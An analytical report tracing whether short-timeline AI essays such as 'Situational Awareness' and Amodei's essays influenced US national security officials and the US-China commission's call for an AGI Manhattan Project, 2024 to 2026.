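# How short-timeline AI essays and scenarios reached national security officials, 2024 to 2026

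## The texts, their readers and the levels of influence

Since June 2024, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have published essays, newspaper articles and scenarios arguing that AI could match or surpass people at most intellectual work by the late 2020s, and that governments should act before it does. Much of the argument concerns national security, particularly whether the United States or China gets such AI first. Officials have since used some of the same language and sometimes the same dates. It is hard to tell whether they got either from the texts, because they also learn about AI from company lobbyists, their own analysts and the products on their phones.

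### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, but definitions vary. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, described it as AI that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of what a government-run AGI programme would need, uses the term only for AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote instead of "powerful AI", which he described as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Two officials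 who both talk about "AGI by 2027" may therefore expect systems with quite different abilities.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Several of these writers expect it to follow AGI quickly because AI systems will do the work of AI researchers. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) has the simplest arithmetic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimated that better algorithms add about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same hardware can do roughly three times as much each year. Over ten years, that is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. He argued that hundreds of millions of AGIs working as researchers could make ten years of this progress in a year or less. Part of this is already happening. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September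 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

People have short timelines if they think AGI is likely within a few years, which in this report means by about 2030. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario forecast, a dated story that makes a prediction concrete by describing how events could unfold. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put the chance of AGI by the end of it below one half. People can easily miss this distinction when somebody repeats the title in a meeting.

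Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, and gave an early model in their story 4 × 10^27, or 200 times GPT-4. Governments care about compute because using more of it tends to make models more capable. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei gave the example that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Purchases on that scale are much harder to hide than ideas, which cross borders easily.

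Chip export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, above all to China. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022 to give the US the largest possible lead in total computing power, according to American Compass' *Trump's Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder*. Amodei recounted that the first round barred the H100, a leading chip from the US company Nvidia, but allowed the H800, and that an update in October 2023 barred the H800 too. A third Nvidia chip, the H20, was still legal when he wrote, and he wanted it banned. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to do more with less compute.

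### The texts

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 as a series of linked essays, and also issued it as a 165-page PDF. The following month Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called in a Washington Post op-ed for a US-led coalition behind "democratic" AI. The Decoder summarised the op-ed's four requests in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, noted in its statement *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* that Altman also wanted clear export controls.

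Amodei has written more of these texts than anyone else. After *Machines of Loving Grace*, he and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump term, addressed the incoming Trump administration in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* followed within weeks. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in it he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. He then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

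| Month | Author | Form | Forecast date | What the author asks of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Essay series | AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible"; superintelligence by the end of the decade | Guard AI labs' secrets against China and stay ahead of it; he expects a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| July 2024 | Altman | Op-ed | No dated forecast | Better security, more infrastructure, trade diplomacy for AI, new global norms |
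| October 2024 | Amodei | Essay | Powerful AI possibly as early as 2026 | A coalition of democracies that secures its own chip supply and limits its rivals' |
| January 2025 | Amodei and Pottinger | Op-ed in The Wall Street Journal | 2027 | Strong export controls |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Essay | 2026–2027 | Enforce the chip controls well and extend them to the H20 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Scenario with two endings | 2027 as the likeliest year, medians later | Nothing; they call it "not a recommendation" |
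| January 2026 | Amodei | Essay | Possibly within one or two years | No chips, chipmaking tools or data centres for China; limited, carefully drawn rules for AI companies |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Essay | AI already speeding up its own development | Require outside evaluators inside AI companies, support limits on the pace of progress, seek agreement with authoritarian governments |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Essay | AI passing people "in domain after domain" | Legislation on testing, evaluators and speed limits; keep the export controls |

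The list could be longer. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) covers several appeals from the last days of July 2026 alone, including a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI down.

Some authors predict what governments will do as well as advising them, which makes their influence harder to judge. Aschenbrenner's government project is largely a prediction, because he thinks the national security state will get involved as the race intensifies, whoever advises it. In an August 2021 scenario, one author of *AI 2027* correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, but the Biden administration need not have taken the idea from him. A policy that arrives as predicted is evidence that the author understood Washington, but it could have arrived even if no official had read the text.

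### The readers in government

Most of the authors' requests concern the US government, where authority over AI is spread across several bodies. The National Security Council staff work for the president, coordinating the departments, drafting presidential memoranda and preparing the meetings where senior officials settle disputes. Many come on loan from other agencies and return after a year or two, taking what they have read with them. Other White House offices, such as the Office of Science and Technology Policy, also work on AI policy, as do the president's personal advisers. An argument that persuades one of these people can reach their superiors quickly, and it usually leaves few written records that outsiders can see.

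The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its staff write the technical thresholds that decide which chips a company may sell to whom, and they handle licence applications, which the Defense, State and Energy departments also review. These officials have the most direct say over the chip export controls Amodei keeps asking for. They also hear from chip companies, which have a lot of money at stake in the wording of the rules.

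The intelligence agencies assess the progress of foreign AI programmes and try to protect American ones from theft. They do not set policy, and they publish very few of their conclusions.

Members of Congress pass laws, approve budgets and question officials in public, but their aides do much of the reading, suggest witnesses and draft the questions. Witnesses submit written statements in advance, which enter the record whether or not any member reads them. Chhabra (2025), for instance, stressed the importance of advanced AI chips to a Senate committee in December 2025, and Pottinger (2026) told a House committee a month later that China was falling further behind in computing power.

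Congress also sets up advisory commissions, such as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Their members hold hearings and publish footnoted, nonbinding recommendations. The only European official who matters here is the president of the European Commission, who proposes EU legislation but has no authority over American chips.

### Five levels of influence

"Influential" can mean that many people in Washington had the PDF, or that the United States did something it otherwise would not have done. Five levels lie between those extremes, and each needs its own evidence:

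1. The text circulates among officials or the people around them.
2. An official reads it.
3. An official cites it.
4. An official adopts its argument.
5. An official decides differently because of it.

Researchers who study how scholarship reaches policy have used ladders like this for decades. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, asked 1,129 Canadian social scientists about six stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. They found that the main barrier was at the first stage, getting research to practitioners at all. An essay that spreads online passes that barrier with little effort, so wide circulation is weak evidence that it reached the higher stages. The scholars themselves answered the questionnaire, so their reports of influencing decisions recorded what they believed about other people's thinking.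 Essayists are no better placed to judge their own influence.

Officials can skip stages, although Landry and colleagues treated each stage as building on the one before. An official can adopt an argument from a colleague's summary without opening the essay, or cite an essay that only the speechwriter has read. Landry and colleagues also describe an older distinction between three uses of knowledge, which is more useful here. In instrumental use (level five), a study leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Conceptual use (level four without level five) changes how people understand a problem but not what they decide. Symbolic use means citing a work to legitimize a view one already holds, and an outside observer may be unable to distinguish it from the other two.

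An official can read and quote an essay without accepting its argument or changing a decision because of it, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose an essay predicts AGI by 2029 and urges Washington to stop selling China the cooling equipment that large data centres need. Congressional aides email it to one another, so it circulates. A deputy secretary in an imaginary Department of Industry reads and annotates it. A week later she quotes its most alarming sentence in a recorded speech announcing grants to train data-centre technicians. When a reporter asks about the 2029 prediction, she says that AGI is probably decades away and that she sees no harm in selling the equipment, so she has not adopted the argument. Nor did the essay change her decision on the grants, because her department had asked Congress for the money eight months before the essay appeared. A newspaper could still accurately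 report that the essay had reached the top of the department.

### What the records can show

An official's own statement, in an interview or a post, is usually the best available evidence that they read a text, but such a statement is easy to make. "I read it" may mean a summary or the first ten pages, and a politician talking to an admirer of the essay has good reason to be polite. A journalist's report that "officials are passing it around", without naming any official, supports level one at most.

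A hearing transcript records who cited a text, when, and in what words, but a reader can still credit the wrong person. If a witness brings up an essay and the senator moves on to the next question, only the witness has cited it. Even a senator who quotes the essay may be reading out an aide's draft. A footnote likewise shows only that someone working on a report had found the text. That person may be a junior researcher, and the footnote may support a minor fact or mark a disagreement.

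Released documents can show higher levels of influence. For example, two drafts of a memo, one from before an official read the essay and one from after, could show that the essay's argument was added and a recommendation changed. But agencies choose much of what they release, and the Freedom of Information Act lets them withhold classified material and internal deliberations. National Security Council papers are presidential records, which the public can begin to request only five years after a president leaves office, or January 2030 for the Biden administration.

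Memoirs are often the first place where an official says outright that a text changed a decision. By then the official knows how things turned out and would rather be seen as foresighted than as having been lobbied. Dates can rule out some of these claims, since a text cannot have influenced a decision that came before it. The chip controls of October 2022 and the update of October 2023 both predate *Situational Awareness*, so only later changes to those controls could qualify for level five. For those changes, process tracing can test a memoirist's claim against the other reasons the official had to act, by comparing the record with the evidence expected under each explanation.

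## "Situational Awareness" and its readers in government

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, two months before he published *Situational Awareness*. Fortune reported in an October 2025 profile that OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner blamed his memo warning that the company could not protect its models and methods from foreign spies. OpenAI denied that the memo was a factor. Lab security became one of the essay's main subjects. Aschenbrenner wrote that he had drawn only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", so officials could not always trace his claims about careless labs to a source.

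### The arithmetic behind "AGI by 2027"

Aschenbrenner makes the forecast in his first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He counts orders of magnitude (OOMs) of "effective compute", which combines the physical compute used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer with ten times the compute and algorithms ten times as efficient has gained two OOMs, or a factor of 100.

"Situational Awareness" first measured the jump from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25, which the essay rounded to a 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. Better algorithms added another one or two orders of magnitude. The essay then projected both trends to the end of 2027, at about half an order of magnitude a year each.

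| OOMs of effective compute | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four more years on trend | His best guess for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 2 | 3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | about 5 |
| As a factor | 30,000–1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The trends alone give 10,000, and the other factor of ten in his best guess has to come from faster spending. Aschenbrenner thought it "very likely" that companies would add two OOMs of physical compute by the end of 2027, with clusters of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. Three OOMs would need a cluster costing over $100 billion, which he called only plausible. His full range ran from three to six OOMs. To show how large five would be, he supposed that GPT-4 took three months to train, and worked out that a lab in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute. (Three months is roughly 130,000 minutes.)

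Aschenbrenner used an analogy to get from the 100,000 figure to AGI, by which he meant a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and argued that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, but left these out of the count. The most important of these changes was giving models more time to think. He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and that a model able to use millions could work on a problem for months.

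People who repeat Aschenbrenner's date for AGI usually leave out his caveat that AGI "might be a long way out" if the current burst of spending growth did not produce it within five to ten years. He expected progress to slow sharply after the early 2030s. Spending on AI cannot keep growing tenfold every few years, since by 2030 it would already be a noticeable share of the whole economy. He also warned that labs could run out of good training data.

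### Automated research and military advantage

In the second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He expected progress to speed up by a far smaller factor, because AI research requires experiments and the automated researchers would all share the same limited supply of chips. He assumed they could use those chips at least ten times as efficiently as people do, by avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments, and so fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one.

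The factor of ten is a judgement, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If it were two, the same progress would take five years, enough time for a government to hold hearings and pass laws. Aschenbrenner included the objection he considered best, from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning do not contribute more to progress at the leading labs if extra researchers help so much. He also allowed that automating the last parts of the job could take another year or two, which would delay the tenfold speed-up to 2028.

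*The Free World Must Prevail* bases its military argument on the 1991 Gulf War. Aschenbrenner put the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He argued that superintelligence could compress a century of military research into less than a decade, so a country that got it one to three years before its rivals would have a comparable advantage. He thought this advantage might hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable launchers. He acknowledged that "many frictions" could slow this down, and said only that it would take "a matter of years" to leave other militaries behind.

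Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to be ahead for the sake of safety. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could pause for six months to make sure its systems were under control, but would not risk it with a lead of only two months. He thought an early treaty with China would not work because either side could secretly break it and win, and he would offer Beijing a deal only once the United States was clearly going to prevail. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused him of dangerously making AI a matter of national security.

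### Lab security

Aschenbrenner's most urgent request is in *Lock Down the Labs*, which distinguishes two things a spy could steal, model weights and algorithmic secrets. Weights are the numbers that make up a finished model, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Algorithmic secrets are the methods for building the next model, which an employee can memorize. He thought the secrets were the more pressing problem in 2024 because he expected the methods the labs were then developing to lead to AGI.

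In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that chip export controls might triple the cost of compute for Chinese labs, while American algorithmic secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. If he was right, Washington was accepting large costs to American investors for a smaller advantage than protecting those secrets would bring. He cited Google DeepMind, which had rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance of resisting the most capable states. His proposals included data centres with no connection to outside networks, security clearances for researchers and regular break-in tests by the National Security Agency. He argued that private companies could not manage this without the government.

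The chapter also contains his most precise prediction about espionage, that the United States would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can reliably judge whether this happened, since a successful theft might never become public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national superintelligence programme, said China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his forecasts on a personal blog, concluded that Chinese developers had caught up through published papers and reverse engineering, which could be true even if China had also penetrated the labs.

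### The government project and the officials in the essay

*IV. The Project* describes a government AGI effort that Aschenbrenner calls "The Project", nicknamed the AGI Manhattan Project. The government might work with the labs as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without having to own them, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress had not known about the original Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner suggests that this time the Senate should confirm the key officials.

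Officials appear in several passages, mostly as characters. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns sombre, and people in the Pentagon and in congressional briefings ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project. In the security chapter, the national security adviser "would have a mental breakdown" on learning how the labs protect their secrets, and the leak to China becomes the security establishment's "single greatest regret" of the decade. These lines are easy to quote in a briefing. But when Aschenbrenner addresses the reader directly, he is usually speaking to people in the AI industry. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he tells them that the few people trying to hold things together are "you and your buddies and their buddies".

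In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner presented a government AGI project mainly as a prediction, but he also wrote that if it was inevitable, "earlier seems better", because officials would need a couple of years to secure the labs and learn the subject. An official could act on this advice without accepting the rest of the forecast.

### Who read it

Fortune likened the essay to the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which the American diplomat George Kennan warned about the Soviet Union. Historians know who received the telegram because Kennan sent it to his own department, but Aschenbrenner put his essay on a public website, where anyone could read it without leaving a record.

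There is good evidence of circulation, the first level of influence. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reduced the 165-page essay to ten takeaways less than three weeks after publication, so many people in Washington could have known its argument without reading it. Fortune reported that policymakers and national security officials had circulated the essay "like the juiciest classified NSA assessment", but it did not name any of them or their agencies. The reporter described her sources as more than a dozen friends, former colleagues and acquaintances of Aschenbrenner, along with investors and Silicon Valley insiders. Some of them may well have known what officials were reading, but their accounts would then be second-hand as well as anonymous. The same profile said that Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers, but did not name them.

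The best-known reader with a link to government is Ivanka Trump, who praised the essay on social media, as Fortune reported. She had been a White House adviser in her father's first term but held no office when the essay came out, so her post does not count as a citation, the third level. The post shows that the essay had reached the Trump family, but not whether she mentioned it to her father or whether he took any notice.

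Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that when he read "Situational Awareness," he thought "some general or national security person" would pick it up and decide that it required action. He was guessing at a future reader, though people sometimes repeat the remark as if he had met the general. It is evidence only that the essay struck a well-informed person as likely to move officials. He also told Fortune he was worried that people in Washington who wanted to accelerate AI would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. The Fortune profile lists David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, both Trump administration officials, among the accelerationist voices there, but does not say that either had read it.

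Fortune therefore identifies no official of the Biden or Trump administration as a reader, and its account does not go beyond the first level for anyone in office. Some officials may still have read the essay. Staff who handle classified work rarely discuss their reading in public, and an official might prefer not to credit a 165-page essay by a man in his early twenties. *America's Superintelligence Project* called the essay an "influential manifesto" that had brought the idea of a government project into the mainstream. It linked this to growing calls for government involvement, including the US-China commission's recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI. It also noted that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing such a project for years. An official who favoured one in 2025 could therefore have heard the idea from them rather than from the essay.

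A second source for the lab-security argument appeared within days. The Washington Times (2024) reported on 9 June 2024 that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers and found security practices that would alarm a professional. Gladstone's chief executive described employees taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. The firm already had government clients, so an official who started worrying about lab security that summer is at least as likely to have heard the argument from Gladstone as from Aschenbrenner.

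Similar wording is also weak evidence of influence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race, which sounds a lot like Aschenbrenner's chapter title. But American officials have talked about the free world since the early Cold War, so the phrase could have come from elsewhere.

Aschenbrenner's essay did not prompt the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, because work on the memorandum began before the essay appeared. Aram Gavoor said on a Lawfare podcast that the administration had promised the memorandum in 2023 and given its staff 270 days to produce a draft. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a senior National Security Council official was describing the memorandum's audiences in June 2024, the month the essay was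 published. Someone could still have changed a paragraph after reading the essay, but only the drafts would show it.

### The Lawfare critique

On 2 August 2024 Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, ran a long critique of "Situational Awareness" written by Trent Kannegieter. He worked at an agricultural technology company and was about to start law school, so his article does not record what any agency thought. But he addressed it to policymakers who had to assess the forecast's argument, which suggests he thought some of them were already doing so within two months of its publication.

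Kannegieter argued that the date mattered because leaders who believe a contest for national survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything to win it, including nationalising labs or shutting out foreign researchers. Another ten years, he said, would give them time to work on safety and build trust with other governments. He agreed with Aschenbrenner that the world was not ready for AGI.

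He then identified four "leaps of faith":

- GPT-4 was not comparable to a smart high-schooler. It could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but also invent court cases, which few high-schoolers would do.
- Language models could not reason. The best score on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC was 43%, against a human average of 84%, and GPT-4 never got more than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits.
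- Good training data could run out by about 2028, and much of what experts know was never written down.
- Nobody knew how to stop models making things up, a problem that Aschenbrenner mentioned once in 165 pages. An AI researcher that built each experiment on an invented result would soon be useless.

Aschenbrenner's essay addressed some of this. He expected labs to overcome the data shortage by having models practise on problems and learn from the results, much as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, improved by playing itself. He also expected models to reason better when they could think for longer. Kannegieter replied that these were hopes about future research, which was a fair criticism in August 2024.

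Later models provided the better defence of the essay. Within months of its publication, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts this among his best predictions. It also checked his forecast that models would master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best model he cited scored about 60%, and by May 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 94.3%. These developments contradict Kannegieter's flat statement that language models cannot reason. His point about invented facts has held up better, since models still produce them, although they now do a good deal of research work anyway.

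An official who relied on Kannegieter's article in 2024 would have underestimated how fast the technology was moving. The article hardly addressed the claims that a defence department is best placed to judge, such as whether a two-year lead in AI would defeat a nuclear power.

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside "Situational Awareness". By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune, with stakes in chip and power companies that stood to gain if people believed the essay. Readers in government therefore had reason to discount his enthusiasm for a national building programme. A spokesperson told Fortune that almost all of Aschenbrenner's own wealth was in the fund, so he would lose heavily if his forecast were wrong. That makes it more likely that he believed the forecast, but it doesn't show that his policy advice was disinterested.

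### What he expected of governments, and what they did

Aschenbrenner expected The Project by 2027 or 2028, so none of his main predictions about it has failed yet. The table compares those predictions with events through May 2026, as recorded in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

| What he expected | The record by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading labs merge into a national effort | They remained separate and competed with each other; Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract |
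| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power | It had not; the largest plan, the $500 billion Stargate programme, belonged to OpenAI and its partners |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop AGI | They had not; the Trump administration preferred separate commercial deals |
| The government keeps the largest AI data centres out of dictatorships (his advice more than his prediction) | It approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia |

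The administration also loosened the chip export controls that Aschenbrenner had called "incredibly prescient". On lab security, he had wanted a crash programme in 2024, but the best-organised effort seems to be voluntary. In a talk titled *Security*, a co-leader of the Security Level 5 Task Force described about 40 people from across the industry working to give American labs the option of top-level protection within three years. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in March 2026 Anthropic exposed information about an unreleased model through a misconfigured website system, and later that month accidentally published the source code of its programming tool.

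Some of what Aschenbrenner predicted happened in a weaker form. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science. The order invoked the Manhattan Project, but the labs and their funding stayed where they were. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoking some of Biden's restrictions, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Aschenbrenner had argued that American AI labs had a duty to work with the military, but so had many other people, including companies that wanted military contracts.

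Aschenbrenner's most accurate prediction was about what would get the government's attention. He expected officials to step in after a frightening demonstration, such as AI that could hack critical systems by itself. In 2026 Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into software that the White House opposed the company's plan to let about 120 companies use it instead of 50, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported. At the same time, the administration was trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose. Aschenbrenner had imagined the labs and the security agencies working more closely together at this stage, but Anthropic and the government were in court. The model's abilities would have given officials the same reason to object to wider access even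 if he had not written "Situational Awareness".

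## The US-China commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government AGI project in the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It sent the report on 19 November 2024 to Patty Murray, president pro tempore of the Senate, and Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House. Many people assume the idea came from Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", published five months earlier.

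### What the commission asked for

The commission asked Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, and the money, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the higher of the two ratings under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill rated orders before ordinary ones.

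The recommendation defines AGI in two inconsistent ways. It first describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second description is closer to superintelligence, and a system that only equalled people would meet only the first. The recommendation includes no forecast date or budget.

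All 12 commissioners voted for the report and agreed that the AGI Manhattan Project recommendation was among the ten most important of its 32. The report also covers Hong Kong, the Middle East and unsafe consumer goods, so the vote does not show how strongly any commissioner felt about AGI.

### The evidence behind it

The recommendation appears without footnotes at the front of the commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which has more than 600 endnotes. Neither the chapter's section on AI nor its closing discussion of implications mentions AGI. They describe the Chinese government's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and the Chinese military's purchases of AI for drones and surveillance. Of almost 2,000 military contracts that China awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI.

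Most of the chapter's comparisons put the United States ahead:

- An August 2024 estimate had Chinese chipmakers about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.
- Industry insiders thought Chinese generative AI trailed by at least a year, and the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba said at least two. Some analysts believed that by June 2024 two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 on some measures.
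- In 2022, 57% of the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the United States and 12% in China, although China's share had been below 3% three years earlier.

These figures could support spending more on AI, but they are not evidence that China was trying to build AGI, which the word "racing" suggests. However, the commission received classified briefings from the intelligence agencies and could put what it learned in a classified annex, so its members may have had evidence that outsiders cannot check.

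The chapter contains some elementary mistakes about the technology. It refers to a nonexistent model, "ChatGPT-3", and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". An AI researcher would probably have caught both mistakes, which suggests that the commission consulted few people from the AI labs, or that the experts it consulted did not see the final text.

### Jacob Helberg and the February hearing

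The recommendation's main public advocate was Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. When the report came out, he told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. He may not have drafted the recommendation. Five of the 12 commissioners who approved the report were not listed as members in February 2024, when the commission held its main hearing on technology, so a newer member could have proposed it.

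Helberg co-chaired that hearing, four months before Aschenbrenner published his essay. The transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), shows that he already held much of the view behind the recommendation. He described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle, and warned against underestimating how much intelligence would change military power over the next decade. He argued that the United States would lose if it only kept level with China, because a country with four times as many people and equal productivity could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military. He wanted America's goal to be "technology dominance."

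Helberg talked about the race and the military stakes in that statement, but he did not mention AGI or a Manhattan Project. The goal of AGI and the comparison with the atomic bomb came later.

### Did the idea come from "Situational Awareness"?

Neither the essay nor Aschenbrenner appears in the chapter's first 272 endnotes, which cover AI chips, computing power, models, data and researchers. The later notes cover battlefield AI, robots, quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, where an essay about AGI would be an unlikely source. The commission did cite Matt Pottinger, who later wrote an op-ed with Amodei, but only for a 2021 newspaper article about data.

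The February hearing took place before the essay was published. None of the commission's other five hearings that year had AI in its title. Helberg did not mention Aschenbrenner in his remarks to Reuters.

This silence would be stronger evidence if the commission had given a source for the recommendation. It described the chapter's sources as the February hearing, open research and "consultations with experts". Those experts could have included Aschenbrenner, an AI company executive or a personal contact of a commissioner.

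The best evidence for a link between "Situational Awareness" and the recommendation is the timing. The commission's research in February was about AI in general, and its staff's AI section never discusses AGI. By 11 October, when the report's coverage ends, AGI had become the subject of the commission's first recommendation. The idea probably came from outside the staff's research, and "Situational Awareness" was circulating in Washington during those months. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media in late September. But other people were also telling Washington to stay ahead in AI that summer, including Altman in his July op-ed. On 12 September the White House met leading AI and data-centre companies to discuss how to build more infrastructure, a meeting the commission cited in its chapter. Such companies had an obvious interest in the kind of contracts the commission went on to recommend.

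The similarity between the commission's phrase and Aschenbrenner's "AGI Manhattan Project" is weak evidence that the commission drew on his essay. Americans have long used the Manhattan Project as shorthand for a large, urgent government programme. The commission had the bomb in mind for another reason too, since its chapter gives China's own bomb programme, Project 596, as an early example of Beijing's national technology drives. Helberg, who worked at Palantir, could also have picked up the comparison in Silicon Valley, where people were using it before the essay appeared.

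The two proposals also differ in substance:

| | "Situational Awareness" | The commission's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What AGI can do | The whole job of an AI researcher or engineer | Everything people can do, and better than the best of them |
| When it arrives | 2027 "strikingly plausible" | No date |
| Role of the companies | The leading labs merge into one national effort | Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies receive contracts |
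| Protecting the labs' secrets | The most urgent task | Not mentioned |

The last row matters most because Aschenbrenner thought a race was pointless while China could steal the results. A commissioner who had adopted his argument would probably have asked for better security at the labs. The commission did worry about espionage, and elsewhere in the chapter it recommended keeping China-based investors off the boards of American technology start-ups. Its members may still have taken the idea of a project from the essay, perhaps through a summary, and left the rest. The public record doesn't prove a link, and nothing in it shows that any commissioner had read the essay.

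### What Congress did, and what the headlines said

By May 2026 Congress had not set up the programme the commission had called for. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order, and the order's comparison to the Manhattan Project could have come from the commission, the essay or general knowledge of history.

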